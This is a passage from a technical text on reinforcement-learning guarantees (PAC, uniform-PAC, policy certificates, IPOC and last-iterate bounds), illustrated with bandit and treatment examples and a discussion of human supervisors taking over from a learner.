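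*Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) reduces the overhead by repeating the whole run about 3 ln(1/δ) times (nine for δ = 0.05), then testing the resulting policies and keeping the best. This doesn't work for someone who has to stop before all the runs and tests have finished.

The agent can't observe its own regret, so an operator who wants to estimate R(T)/T has to rely on a theoretical bound. Worst-case bounds use only known quantities such as S, A and H. Sharper bounds depend on features of the task that the agent doesn't know, such as how much worse each action is than the best one.

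Tirinzoni and colleagues show that the sharper kind of bound can be misleading. They construct tasks with many optimal actions, in which one learner's average gap becomes small after a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with SA. But any algorithm that has to return a near-optimal policy with a guaranteed failure probability needs a number of episodes proportional to SA.

### PAC bounds

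A PAC bound starts from a chosen accuracy ε. The name covers two different guarantees, which I will call mistake bounds and output bounds.

A mistake bound applies to a learner that runs forever. Let N_ε be the number of episodes with a gap above ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ)),

where F is a polynomial. An output bound applies to a learner that decides for itself when it has finished and then returns one policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy has a gap of at most ε, and the bound limits the number of episodes the learner needs.

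*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible rate for learning an ε-optimal policy as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is about 30,000 episodes for ε = 1 and 3 million for ε = 0.1.

An output bound guarantees nothing about the policy if the stop comes before the learner has finished, and a mistake bound guarantees little about it at any time. If the mistake bound F is 1,000, the agent may make all its mistakes in the first 1,000 episodes, or it may act perfectly for a million episodes and then fail 1,000 times in a row.

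A mistake bound also doesn't require the agent to keep improving. A learner whose gap is above ε/2 in every episode can satisfy it. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy. The regret of these algorithms then grows in proportion to T.

A user who knows T in advance can limit the damage by choosing ε to match. If an agent has C/ε² episodes with the maximum gap of H and a gap of ε in the rest, its regret is about

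CH/ε² + εT.

The best choice of ε makes this grow like T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is only 1,000.

These algorithms can also learn extremely slowly in practice. Dann and colleagues compared several of them on random tasks with 3 actions and 10 steps. Even with only five states, three of the PAC algorithms would not have changed their policy once in 10 million episodes. To see them learn, the researchers had to shorten the waiting periods between updates by a factor of 1,000 for two of them and a million for the third, which voided the guarantees.

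### Restarting with a smaller error

A learner with an output bound becomes interruptible if it restarts with a smaller ε each time it finishes. The user keeps the policy from the last finished run while the next run explores. The table uses the 10-state task, where each run takes 30,000/ε² episodes, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows the accuracy a single run could have reached if the user had known the stopping time.

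| Target ε | Episodes in the run | Finishes after | Gap limit just before it finishes | Limit with a known stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 480,000 | 630,000 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.125 | 1,920,000 | 2,550,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Halving ε for each new run makes it four times as long as the last. If the agent is stopped at the worst moment, the bound on the gap is then about 2.3 times what a single run using all the elapsed time could have given. Dividing ε by √2 instead doubles the length of each run, which is the optimal schedule for contract algorithms. The single run would then be at most four times as long as the last completed run. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the time, the bound on the gap is at most twice what the single run could have given.

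Each run can also fail by chance, so the user has to divide δ among the runs, for example as δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. This adds little to the bound, which depends on each share only through its logarithm.

The guarantee covers the policy the user holds, not the one the agent is using. In a hospital study, it would cover the treatment rule doctors adopt when the study stops, but not the treatments patients receive during it. If every run starts without data, the agent also repeats its early mistakes after each restart, so large performance gaps recur.

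### Uniform-PAC bounds

Dann and colleagues proposed a guarantee that covers every accuracy at once. A learner is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for all ε > 0.

An ordinary mistake bound holds for one chosen ε, which the algorithm may use in its design. A uniform-PAC learner doesn't receive an ε, and a single run has to satisfy the bounds for every ε at once.

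This has several consequences, all with the same probability of at least 1 − δ. The learner satisfies a mistake bound for any ε the user cares about. Its gap also tends to 0, because for each ε there is a last episode with a gap above ε. And its regret is low. To see why, suppose that N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε, and sort the first T gaps from largest to smallest. The j-th largest can be no more than √(C/j), since otherwise too many gaps would exceed that value. Adding these up gives

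R(T) ≤ √C (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT).

So a uniform-PAC bound of the usual form implies regret of order √T, but neither a regret bound nor an ordinary PAC bound implies a uniform-PAC bound.

| Guarantee | Limits | Can continue forever | Policy held after episode k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Sum of the gaps | Large gaps, at a falling rate | Could have any gap |
| PAC, mistake bound | Number of gaps above one ε | Gaps of up to ε | Could have any gap |
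| PAC, output bound | Gap of the final policy | Not applicable | Unknown until the learner finishes, then at most ε |
| Uniform-PAC | Number of gaps above every ε | Only gaps that shrink to 0 | Could have any gap, but the gap tends to 0 |

With probability up to δ, a uniform-PAC learner may settle on a bad policy and keep it forever. Its regret is low in the other runs, but its expected regret over all runs can still grow in proportion to T. Uniform-PAC learners therefore don't contradict the theorem that low expected regret requires infinitely many mistakes.

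### The growing bonus

Most optimistic algorithms with low regret are not uniform-PAC because of how they calculate their bonuses. UCB1 and UCB-VI use bonuses of roughly √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is how often the agent has tried the action. Because ln T keeps growing, the agent keeps returning to every action forever, as UCB1 does with the sure arm.

The remedy is a bonus that depends on the action's own count and not on elapsed time. Such a bonus must remain valid for an unlimited number of observations, which is what a confidence sequence provides. UBEV, the algorithm that Dann and colleagues designed for this purpose, uses

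φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n),

with the ln ln n term set to 0 for very small n.

The bandit with a sure arm worth 1/2 and a risky arm worth 3/4 on average shows the difference. With δ = 0.05, the UBEV bonus of the sure arm falls below 1/4 after 158 pulls, so its score falls below 3/4 and stays there. The risky arm's score stays at or above 3/4 as long as its interval is correct. So with probability at least 95%, UBEV pulls the sure arm at most 158 times, even in an endless run. The table shows how many times each algorithm has pulled the sure arm, assuming for simplicity that the risky arm's observed average is always exactly 3/4.

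| Episodes | UCB1 | UBEV |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 75 |
| 1 million | 425 | 153 |
| 1 billion | 663 | 157 |
| 1 trillion | 885 | 158 |

UCB1 adds about 220 mistakes for every thousandfold increase in time.

### How UBEV works in longer tasks

UBEV keeps a count, an average reward and a record of the states that followed for each combination of state, action and step. Before every episode, it plans backwards like other optimistic algorithms. It scores each action by adding two estimates, the average reward plus φ and the average value of the following state plus φ times the number of steps remaining. It caps each estimate at the largest value it could plausibly have.

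The proof extends the argument for optimism in bandits. If all the intervals are correct, the gap of an episode is at most a sum of interval widths, weighted by how likely the policy is to visit each state. So if the gap is above ε, the policy has a fair chance of visiting states on which the agent has little data. Each such episode tends to add data on those states, so only a limited number can occur before the intervals become narrow.

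With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is, for all ε at once, at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S),

again up to logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a mistake bound better than SAH³/ε², so for small ε the result is within a factor of H of the best possible. At moderate accuracy the difference is larger. In the task with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, the formula allows 300 million episodes with a gap above 0.1, against a lower limit of about 3 million. The proof also has constants in the thousands. The formula is useful for comparing algorithms, but it would be a poor forecast of how many mistakes a real agent will make.

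The new bonus also helped in practice. On the random tasks, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that was nearly identical except for its bonus.

Researchers have since extended uniform-PAC bounds beyond small tasks where the agent can keep a separate record for each state. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) proves such bounds for one class of linear models, provided that actions have fixed results. Steier lists uniform-PAC guarantees for very large neural networks as an open problem, at least under assumptions that users could check from data.

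### When the bad episodes occur

A uniform-PAC bound limits how many bad episodes occur but not when they occur. In the bandit, UBEV makes 75 of its 158 mistakes in the first 1,000 episodes, and under the same simplifying assumption it makes the last one after about 1.2 billion episodes. Someone who has counted 157 mistakes knows that at most one remains, but most tasks are too complex for an observer to tell which episodes were mistakes.

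If the stop comes at a random point in the first K episodes, chosen independently of the data, the chance of being left with a gap above ε is at most F/K plus the failure probability δ. In the task with 10 states, bringing F/K below 1% for a gap of 0.1 would take 30 billion episodes. This bound doesn't apply to a stop prompted by the agent's behaviour, because the behaviour that alarms an operator may be more common in episodes with a gap above ε.

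The intervals that UBEV computes before each episode contain more specific information, since they are wide where the agent has little data. The uniform-PAC bound depends only on ε, δ and the size of the task, so it does not change as the agent gathers data.

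## Certificates that state how good the current policy is

A hospital that treats patients using a learning program's current policy needs to know, before each patient, how bad that policy could be. Regret and PAC bounds describe the whole run, so they can't provide this guarantee for a single episode. An optimistic learner's inflated estimates already give an upper bound on the expected return of any policy, and the same data can give a lower bound on the expected return of its current policy. Dann and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a learner should output both bounds before every episode, as a policy certificate.

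A policy certificate has two parts:

- the return certificate, I_k, an interval that should contain the return of the policy π_k;
- the optimality certificate, ε_k, a number that should be at least as large as the policy's optimality gap.

A clinic could require a minimum treatment outcome and put a doctor in charge whenever the interval extends below that minimum. A company that uses a learning program for customer service could charge less for a call if the optimality certificate is large.

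The table gives example numbers for the bandit with a sure arm worth 1/2 and a risky arm worth 3/4 on average. It uses confidence intervals from ORLC, an algorithm described below, with δ = 0.05, and assumes that the risky arm's observed average is exactly 3/4.

| Pulls of risky arm | Pulls of sure arm | Next pull | Return certificate | Optimality certificate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
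| 1,000 | 50 | risky | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1,088 | 50 | sure | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.64 | 1/4 |
| 1,088 | 51 | risky | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.14 | 0 |

In the second row, the top of the risky arm's interval has just fallen below the top of the sure arm's, so the learner goes back to the sure arm for one pull. The certificate jumps before the pull, which gives an operator time to step in. Dann and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated bandit with 100 arms, where the certificates rose whenever the learner's performance dropped.

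The certificates are larger than the true gaps because they allow for every possibility the data haven't ruled out. They also cover only the expected return, and Dann and colleagues leave certificates for the risk of bad outcomes to future work.

### IPOC bounds

A learner could always output the interval from 0 to H and an optimality certificate of H. These would be valid, because the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, but uninformative. Dann and colleagues therefore require certificates to be valid and to shrink. They call the combined guarantee an IPOC bound, for "individual policy certificates".

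A learner has an IPOC bound F if it outputs π_k, I_k and ε_k before every episode k, with ε_k at least as large as the width of I_k, and if two conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is validity:

ρ(π_k) ∈ I_k and Δ_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

The other condition limits the size of the certificates, and it comes in two versions. In the cumulative version, for every number of episodes T,

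ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ F(W, T, δ).

In the mistake version, for every threshold ε > 0,

number of episodes with ε_k > ε ≤ F(W, ε, δ).

W stands for properties of the task, such as the numbers of states, actions and steps.

Since no gap exceeds its certificate, a cumulative IPOC bound is also a regret bound, and a mistake IPOC bound is also a uniform-PAC bound. A mistake IPOC bound of the usual form implies a cumulative IPOC bound. The reverse is false, because certificates can be large infinitely often even if their sum grows slowly, just as gaps can under a regret bound.

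The user can see the certificates, which is their advantage over regret and uniform-PAC bounds. If the certificates are valid, every bad episode gets a large number in advance, although some good episodes do too.

### Keeping the best certified policy

If every episode has the same task, certificates make a learner interruptible. The program keeps the policy with the smallest optimality certificate so far, so whoever stops the learner gets that policy and an upper bound on how far it is from optimal.

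With probability 1 − δ, all the certificates are valid at once, so the smallest of a million certificates remains valid even though this kind of selection would invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. For the same reason, an operator may stop the learner because a certificate looks good.

The waiting time follows from the fact that the smallest of several numbers is never larger than their average. Suppose the certificates have a sum of at most √(CT) after T episodes, for every T. Then

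smallest certificate ≤ (ε₁ + … + ε_T) / T ≤ √(CT) / T = √(C/T).

This is at most ε when T ≥ C/ε². With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000/0.01, or one million episodes. The certificates for those episodes sum to at most 100,000, so at least one of them is 0.1 or less.

| Stop after | Stored certificate is at most |
|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 1 |
| 100,000 episodes | 0.32 |
| 1 million episodes | 0.1 |
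| 100 million episodes | 0.01 |

The general formula in the 2019 paper also covers bounds that are sums of several such terms, but its constant is about four times as large. With a mistake IPOC bound, at most F certificates exceed ε, so one of the first F + 1 must be ε or less.

The table gives only the worst case, and the stored certificate may be much smaller. A user can sometimes tighten it further. The lowest upper end of any return certificate so far is an upper bound on the best policy's return, and subtracting the lower end of the stored policy's interval from that bound sometimes gives a smaller certificate.

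The same idea is useful when a learner must decide when to stop. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) presents BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the gap of its current policy and stops once this bound is at most ε. This avoids the many extra episodes needed if the learner draws a past policy at random. Averaging the past policies would avoid them too, but the right average depends on how often each policy visits each state, which the agent can't calculate without the true transition probabilities.

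For small ε, BPI-UCBVI needs at most on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes, but the constant in the theorem exceeds 10¹⁵ even before its logarithmic factor, which is too large for the formula to be usable in planning a study. The bound that BPI-UCBVI computes during a run is more useful because it reflects that run's data. It also holds after every episode, and BPI-UCBVI uses ε only to decide when to stop, so a user who runs out of time early can still take the policy with the smallest bound so far.

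### How ORLC computes its certificates

A learner could in principle get certificates by running a separate method that estimates a policy's return from past data. Most such methods assume that the policy was fixed before the data were collected, but a learner derives its policy from those same data. These methods also don't estimate the best possible return, and evaluating every policy to find it is infeasible when there are exponentially many. Dann and colleagues instead modify an optimistic algorithm, which already calculates an upper limit on the best return.

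Their algorithm for finite tasks is ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates". Before each episode it does the following:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action a in each state s. It also calculates the average reward r̂(s, a) and the share of times that each possible next state followed. These shares are its empirical model of the task.
2. It starts at the last step, h = H, and works backwards. For every state and action it calculates an upper value, U, and a lower value, L:

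   U_h(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + average of U_{h+1} over the next states + ψ

   L_h(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + average of L_{h+1} over the next states − ψ

Here ψ is a width that shrinks as the count grows. Both values stay between 0 and the number of steps left.
3. In each state, its policy takes the action with the highest upper value. That action's U and L become the upper and lower values of the state.
4. It outputs the policy. The return certificate runs from the lower to the upper value of the starting state, and the optimality certificate is the difference between the two.

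The agent then runs the episode and adds the results to its counts.

In step 3, the state takes the lower value of the chosen action, even if another action has a higher one, because the lower value has to describe the policy that the agent will follow.

Suppose a course of treatment has two visits, and the doctor chooses between drugs A and B at the first. For the second visit, the algorithm has already found values between 0.7 and 1.0 for a patient who has improved, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for one who hasn't.

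| First drug | Average reward | Patients who improved | ψ | U | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 60% | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.2 | 50% | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.25 |

For example, drug A has U = 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.20. The policy chooses drug B, which has the higher upper value because there is little data on it. The return certificate is 0.25 to 1.35 and the optimality certificate is 1.10, on a scale from 0 to 2.

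If learning stopped now, drug A would be the safer choice. No policy can earn more than 1.35, and starting with A earns at least 0.70, so its gap to the best policy is at most 0.65. A user who has to stop wants the policy with the best proven result, which may not be the one an optimistic learner runs because it could be best.

Apart from the limits on the values, the difference between U and L at each step is 2ψ plus the average difference at the next step. The certificate is therefore twice the expected sum of the widths ψ over the episode, according to the empirical model. It is large when the policy is likely to visit states where the agent has taken the chosen action only a few times.

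### Why the lower values also speed up learning

ORLC needs fewer episodes because it calculates lower bounds on values. Suppose an action leads to one of several states that are all worth about 5. The agent then needs little data on how likely each state is, and a narrow width is enough. If the states are worth anything between 0 and 9, it needs much more data. An efficient algorithm should therefore make the width ψ depend on how much the values of the next states vary.

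The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the true values. It can measure the variation in its upper values, but these may be far too high for states it has rarely visited. Earlier algorithms allowed for this error with a general theoretical limit, which made their widths larger than necessary. In ORLC, the true optimal value lies between L and U, so U − L limits the error directly. The width is

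ψ = (1 + √12 σ) φ + 45SH² φ² + (average of U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}) / H,

where σ is the standard deviation of the upper values over the next states. The quantity φ comes from a confidence sequence and shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state:

φ = √(0.52 × (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)) / n).

Learning also improves the certificates. The current policy's value is hard to estimate because the policy depends on the same random data as the estimate. Methods usually handle this with intervals that hold for every possible set of values at once, which makes the intervals wider by a factor of √S, or 10 for a task with 100 states. ORLC instead builds its intervals around the value of the best policy, which doesn't depend on the data, and then allows for the difference between the two policies' values. That difference is also at most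 U − L, and it shrinks as the agent learns.

Dann and colleagues compared ORLC with UBEV and with UCBVI-BF, a variant of UCB-VI whose bonuses account for variation. On random tasks with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ORLC found the best policy much faster than either, and its lead was larger with 50 steps.

### How many large certificates to expect

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which ORLC outputs a certificate above ε is at most of order

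(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) × ln(1/δ)

for every ε at once, leaving out other logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than SAH²/ε². This lower limit comes from PAC learning, since any learner with a mistake IPOC bound can also deliver an ε-optimal policy within about that many episodes. (The rate of SAH³/ε² for PAC learning applies when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. ORLC assumes that they don't.)

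The term with ε² reflects the randomness of rewards and transitions, which any learner has to average out. The other term is the price of not knowing the transition probabilities at the start, and it arises from the part of ψ that contains φ². For 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, and without the factor ln(1/δ), the two terms are:

| ε | SAH²/ε² | S²AH³/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 3 million |
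| 0.01 | 30 million | 30 million |
| 0.001 | 3 billion | 300 million |

The bound matches the lower limit only when ε is about 1/(SH) or less. In this example, that threshold is 0.01, or 0.1% of the largest possible gap. At the accuracies most users would care about, the initial data requirement makes up most of the bound.

The certificates have the same weakness. In this task, with δ = 0.05, the term 45SH²φ² stays above 1 until the agent has taken the same action in the same state about 380,000 times. Before that, every upper value is at its maximum and every lower value is 0, so the certificate is 10, the largest possible gap. Dann and colleagues also give a version of ORLC that uses the narrowest of several valid widths. It has the same guarantee, and they used it in their experiments.

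### When the certificates are valid

The proof relies on several conditions, and the algorithm can't check most of them.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Finite numbers of states and actions | With continuous measurements, the agent may never see the same state twice, so its counts stay at 0 or 1 and the certificates never shrink |
| A task that doesn't change | Old data describe a task that no longer exists |
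| Rewards between 0 and 1 | A rare, very large loss can be missing from the data, and the intervals don't allow for it |
| A fresh start for each episode | A robot damaged in one episode begins the next in a worse position than the certificate assumes |
| A correct type of model | If something the agent can't see affects the outcome, the averages depend on how the data arose |

The starting state can vary from one run to the next. Ménard and colleagues note that if its probabilities stay fixed, one can add an artificial first state that leads to the real one at random.

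A change in the task is particularly dangerous because the certificates may keep shrinking. Suppose the risky arm's chance of winning falls from 3/4 to 1/4 after 10,000 pulls. A thousand pulls later, its average is still 0.70 and its optimality certificate is about 0.05, although its true gap is now 0.25.

Certificates also depend on the reward the designers chose. For the delivery robot whose reward ignores collisions, a small certificate shows only that the robot is nearly as fast as possible.

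### When a human takes over after a large certificate

The obvious use of certificates is to let a human take over whenever a certificate is too large. But the theorem assumes that the agent runs its own policy in every episode. If a human takes over in some episodes, the certificates can remain valid but may stop shrinking.

The proof that U and L are correct depends on what follows from each action and does not assume that the agent chose it. A drug has the same effect whether the program or the doctor prescribes it, so the doctor's episodes are valid data as long as the program records the treatment the patient actually received.

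This fails if the doctor acts on information that the program lacks. Suppose half of all patients look strong to the doctor and recover with a new drug 80% of the time, while the others recover 20% of the time, so the true average is 50%. If the doctor gives the drug only to patients who look strong and doesn't record why, the program's estimate approaches 80%, and its interval narrows around that wrong value.

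A certificate also gives no guarantee for an episode that the agent begins and a doctor finishes, because it covers only episodes in which the agent follows its own policy from start to end.

The proof that the certificates shrink requires the agent to run its own policy. In the bandit, suppose a supervisor takes over whenever the optimality certificate exceeds 0.3 and always pulls the sure arm. At the start, both arms have a certificate of 1. After a few dozen takeovers, the sure arm's upper value has fallen well below 1, while the risky arm's is still 1. The learner therefore proposes the risky arm, but the supervisor pulls the sure arm instead, so the learner gets no new data on the risky one. This can go on forever, with a gap of 1/4 in every episode, even though every certificate is correct.

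An optimistic learner prefers policies it knows little about, so the rule removes exactly the episodes that would have made the certificates smaller. In longer tasks the stall may be only partial, since the supervisor's actions also produce data on some of the states the agent wants to visit.

One remedy is to let some proposals through at random. The risky arm's certificate falls below 0.3 after 241 pulls, so if the supervisor allows one proposal in ten, the takeovers end after about 2,400 episodes. This resembles the rule in safe interruptibility that an agent must occasionally ignore the button, and it has the same drawback, since some of those episodes may be dangerous. The supervisor can also try the uncertain action personally, under safer conditions, because the count rises no matter who acts. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison,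 combines a teacher's demonstrations with the learner's own exploration, so the learner isn't restricted to what the teacher shows it.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

An older framework avoids the stall by assuming a more helpful teacher. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which a program must answer each question in a series correctly to within ε or reply "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must never give a wrong answer, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed bound.

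The simplest case with noise is a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. The program replies "I don't know" and watches the coin land

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

times, then gives the average from then on. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 tosses.

Li and colleagues also show how the framework helps an agent that has to explore. An agent travels repeatedly through a small network of roads and knows three features of each road, but not how much each feature adds to the cost. It first takes a route that costs 13. One set of weights that fits the observed costs makes this route look like the cheapest, so an agent that trusts those weights would keep taking it and never find the route that costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from what it has seen and which are unknown. It treats an unknown cost as zero, which leads it to try the other route. With three features, it can take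 a route that isn't the best at most three times, because each time it learns about a new combination of features.

The questions may come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. This matters in reinforcement learning because the agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets.

A learner that refuses to guess can end up saying "I don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose a program has to learn which of n yes-or-no conditions must all be true for an alarm to sound. If it is allowed to make mistakes, it can guess "no alarm" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to reply "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or about a million times for 40 conditions.

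Dann and colleagues say that IPOC bounds in a sense generalise KWIK. A KWIK learner gives a yes-or-no answer for one accuracy chosen in advance, whereas an IPOC certificate is a number that the user can compare with any threshold.

The frameworks also differ in what a human contributes. In KWIK learning, the teacher answers the question that the learner couldn't. When a supervisor takes over from a reinforcement learner, the learner sees what happens after the supervisor's action, which may reveal nothing about the action the learner proposed.

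Both frameworks need the correct class of models. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) points out that standard KWIK learning covers only learners that can represent the real environment exactly.

### Certificates beyond small finite tasks

ORLC keeps a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm for finite tasks whose rewards and dynamics depend on a context, but leave continuous states for future work. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) replaces separate counts with a linear model of the task, but its bound limits how many episodes are bad without identifying which ones.

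Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate falls below the user's tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise. He also warns against applying bounds for linear models to features taken from an arbitrary neural network, because the assumptions fail and the bounds can give misleading confidence. He suggests fitting a linear model to data from random actions and checking its errors on new data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the model is too simple.

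Recent work on neural networks certifies the return instead of the optimality gap. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) computes bounds on performance while simulated robots learn to move. For HalfCheetah, the bounds became informative within 100,000 steps and kept tightening as the policy improved, but widened when performance fluctuated.

Other methods test the policy after training ends. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) trained agents for 300,000 steps, ran each for 100 episodes to calculate a bound on its return, and checked the bound on another 100 episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) treats the policy as a black box, so a buyer could test a supplier's policy without seeing inside it. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average. With 10,000 test runs, a score between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the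 true average is at most 0.012 below the observed one. As with an ordinary confidence interval, the tester has to fix the number of runs in advance.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this restriction with a lower bound that users can check at any time. In one experiment, the bound held at all 2,000 steps in 218 of 220 runs. In another, it was correct in 551 of 560 runs after 2,000 episodes with verified outcomes.

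*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses test results to decide whether to deploy a policy, reject it or abstain, with a conventional controller as a fallback. It concentrates its tests on the conditions where the policy begins to fail. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, it wrongly approved deployment 4.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

A return certificate for a finished policy is easier to obtain than a limit on its gap from the best possible policy, because the tester can run the policy many times to estimate its return. Limiting the gap also requires an upper limit on what any policy could earn, which repeated runs of one policy can't provide. Sometimes the maximum possible reward is a good enough upper limit. If a policy succeeds at least 90% of the time, its gap can't exceed 10 percentage points, since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. But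 if it succeeds 50% of the time, the same reasoning gives a limit of 50 points, even when the task is so hard that no policy could do better.

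## Bounds on the policy in use at every round

A learner that stores its best certified policy can return it whenever someone stops the program. While the program runs, however, the learner treats patients with a different policy, often one it has little data on, so the stored policy doesn't help them. The hospital can't solve this by treating everyone with the stored policy, because the learner would get no data on the alternatives and the stored policy would stop improving.

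Two kinds of guarantee apply to the policy in use. One bounds its optimality gap in every episode, and the bound shrinks over time. The other limits how much worse the policy can be than a trusted baseline, such as the hospital's existing treatment rule.

### A shrinking limit on the gap

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define a guarantee of the first kind. A learner has a uniform last-iterate guarantee if there is a function F such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

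Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every round t.

A round is an episode, and the last iterate is the policy in use in the latest round. F must be a product of powers of 1/t, ln t and ln(1/δ). The definition allows a constant F, so the guarantee is informative only if F contains a positive power of 1/t.

Unlike a uniform-PAC bound, this guarantee limits when bad rounds can occur. If F, the limit on the gap at round t, is C/√t, then the gap can exceed ε only in the first C²/ε² rounds, so the learner is also uniform-PAC. Summing the limits over T rounds gives a regret of at most 2C√T. The limit also holds if an operator stops the learner because of something in the data.

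In general, F can't shrink faster than 1/√t. If F were c/t^0.6, for example, the regret after T rounds would be at most 2.5c × T^0.4. But for any bandit algorithm there are tasks where the regret is of order √T, which is larger.

### Elimination on a small bandit

Elimination algorithms achieve this rate. They keep a list of arms that could still be the best, pull those arms in turn, and remove an arm once its whole confidence interval lies below that of another arm. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the interval for an arm with n pulls extends

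√(ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n))

on either side of its average, where K is the number of arms. The table follows this algorithm on the bandit with a sure arm worth 1/2 and a risky arm worth 3/4 on average. It assumes that δ is 0.05 and that the risky arm's observed average is exactly 3/4.

| Pulls of each arm | Interval of sure arm | Interval of risky arm | Sure arm on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 to 0.767 | 0.483 to 1.017 | Yes |
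| 300 | 0.334 to 0.666 | 0.584 to 0.916 | Yes |
| 569 | 0.3751 to 0.6249 | 0.6251 to 0.8749 | No |

After about 570 pulls of each arm, the intervals separate and the algorithm never pulls the sure arm again. Unlike UCB1, it has no growing bonus that would bring the arm back. If both intervals are correct, the risky arm is better, so there is no reason to return to the sure arm. However, with probability up to δ, at least one interval is wrong, and the algorithm may then permanently remove the best arm.

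The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of arms. An arm stays on the list only if its interval overlaps that of the best arm, so its gap is at most four times the margin in the formula above. Since the algorithm pulls the remaining arms equally often, each has had at least about t/K pulls by round t. Liu and colleagues obtain

Δ_t ≤ √(14K ln(4Kt²/δ) / t).

For two arms and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.73 after 1,000 rounds, 0.26 after 10,000 and 0.03 after a million. A hospital could calculate these numbers before treating anyone, whereas an optimality certificate depends on data from the run. But because the formula has to cover the worst case, it doesn't rule out the sure arm, which has a gap of 1/4, until about round 10,600. The algorithm in the example dropped that arm after about 1,140 rounds.

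### Why optimistic algorithms fall short

UCB1 can't have a useful guarantee of this kind, because it pulls the sure arm infinitely often. Each of those pulls has a gap of 1/4, so no bound that shrinks to zero can hold at every round.

The algorithm lil'UCB avoids the growing bonus. Its bonus depends only on the arm's own number of pulls, n:

U(n) = √((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n).

It therefore pulls a worse arm only a limited number of times, but the last of those pulls can come very late. Liu and colleagues prove this for two arms with fixed rewards that differ by Δ. The algorithm pulls the worse arm only when

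U(pulls of worse arm) − U(pulls of better arm) ≥ Δ.

Just before its last pull, the worse arm's bonus is slightly above Δ, and afterwards it is at or below Δ. One pull changes the bonus by at most about Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, so the excess over Δ is no larger than that. The better arm's bonus has to shrink below this excess before the last pull can happen. Since the bonus falls like 1/√n after n pulls, this takes at least about 1/Δ⁴ pulls. The last pull, at time t, is a mistake of size Δ, which is at least of order t^(−1/4).

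After a million rounds, t^(−1/4) is 0.032 and 1/√t is 0.001. The actual delay can be longer than the proof requires, because one pull changes the bonus by closer to Δ³ than Δ². UBEV, which uses a similar bonus, makes its last pull of the sure arm after about 1.2 billion episodes in the earlier example. By then, the formula for elimination would allow a gap of only about 0.001, less than 1/200 of the sure arm's gap.

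Optimistic algorithms are still the better choice for a short run. In the first 1,000 episodes of the example, UCB1 pulls the sure arm 99 times and UBEV 75 times, while elimination pulls it 500 times. UCB1's total number of pulls of that arm overtakes elimination's only after about 60 million episodes. Liu and colleagues suggest that anyone deploying such algorithms in high-stakes settings should try to find this turning point.

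### Exploring without removing arms

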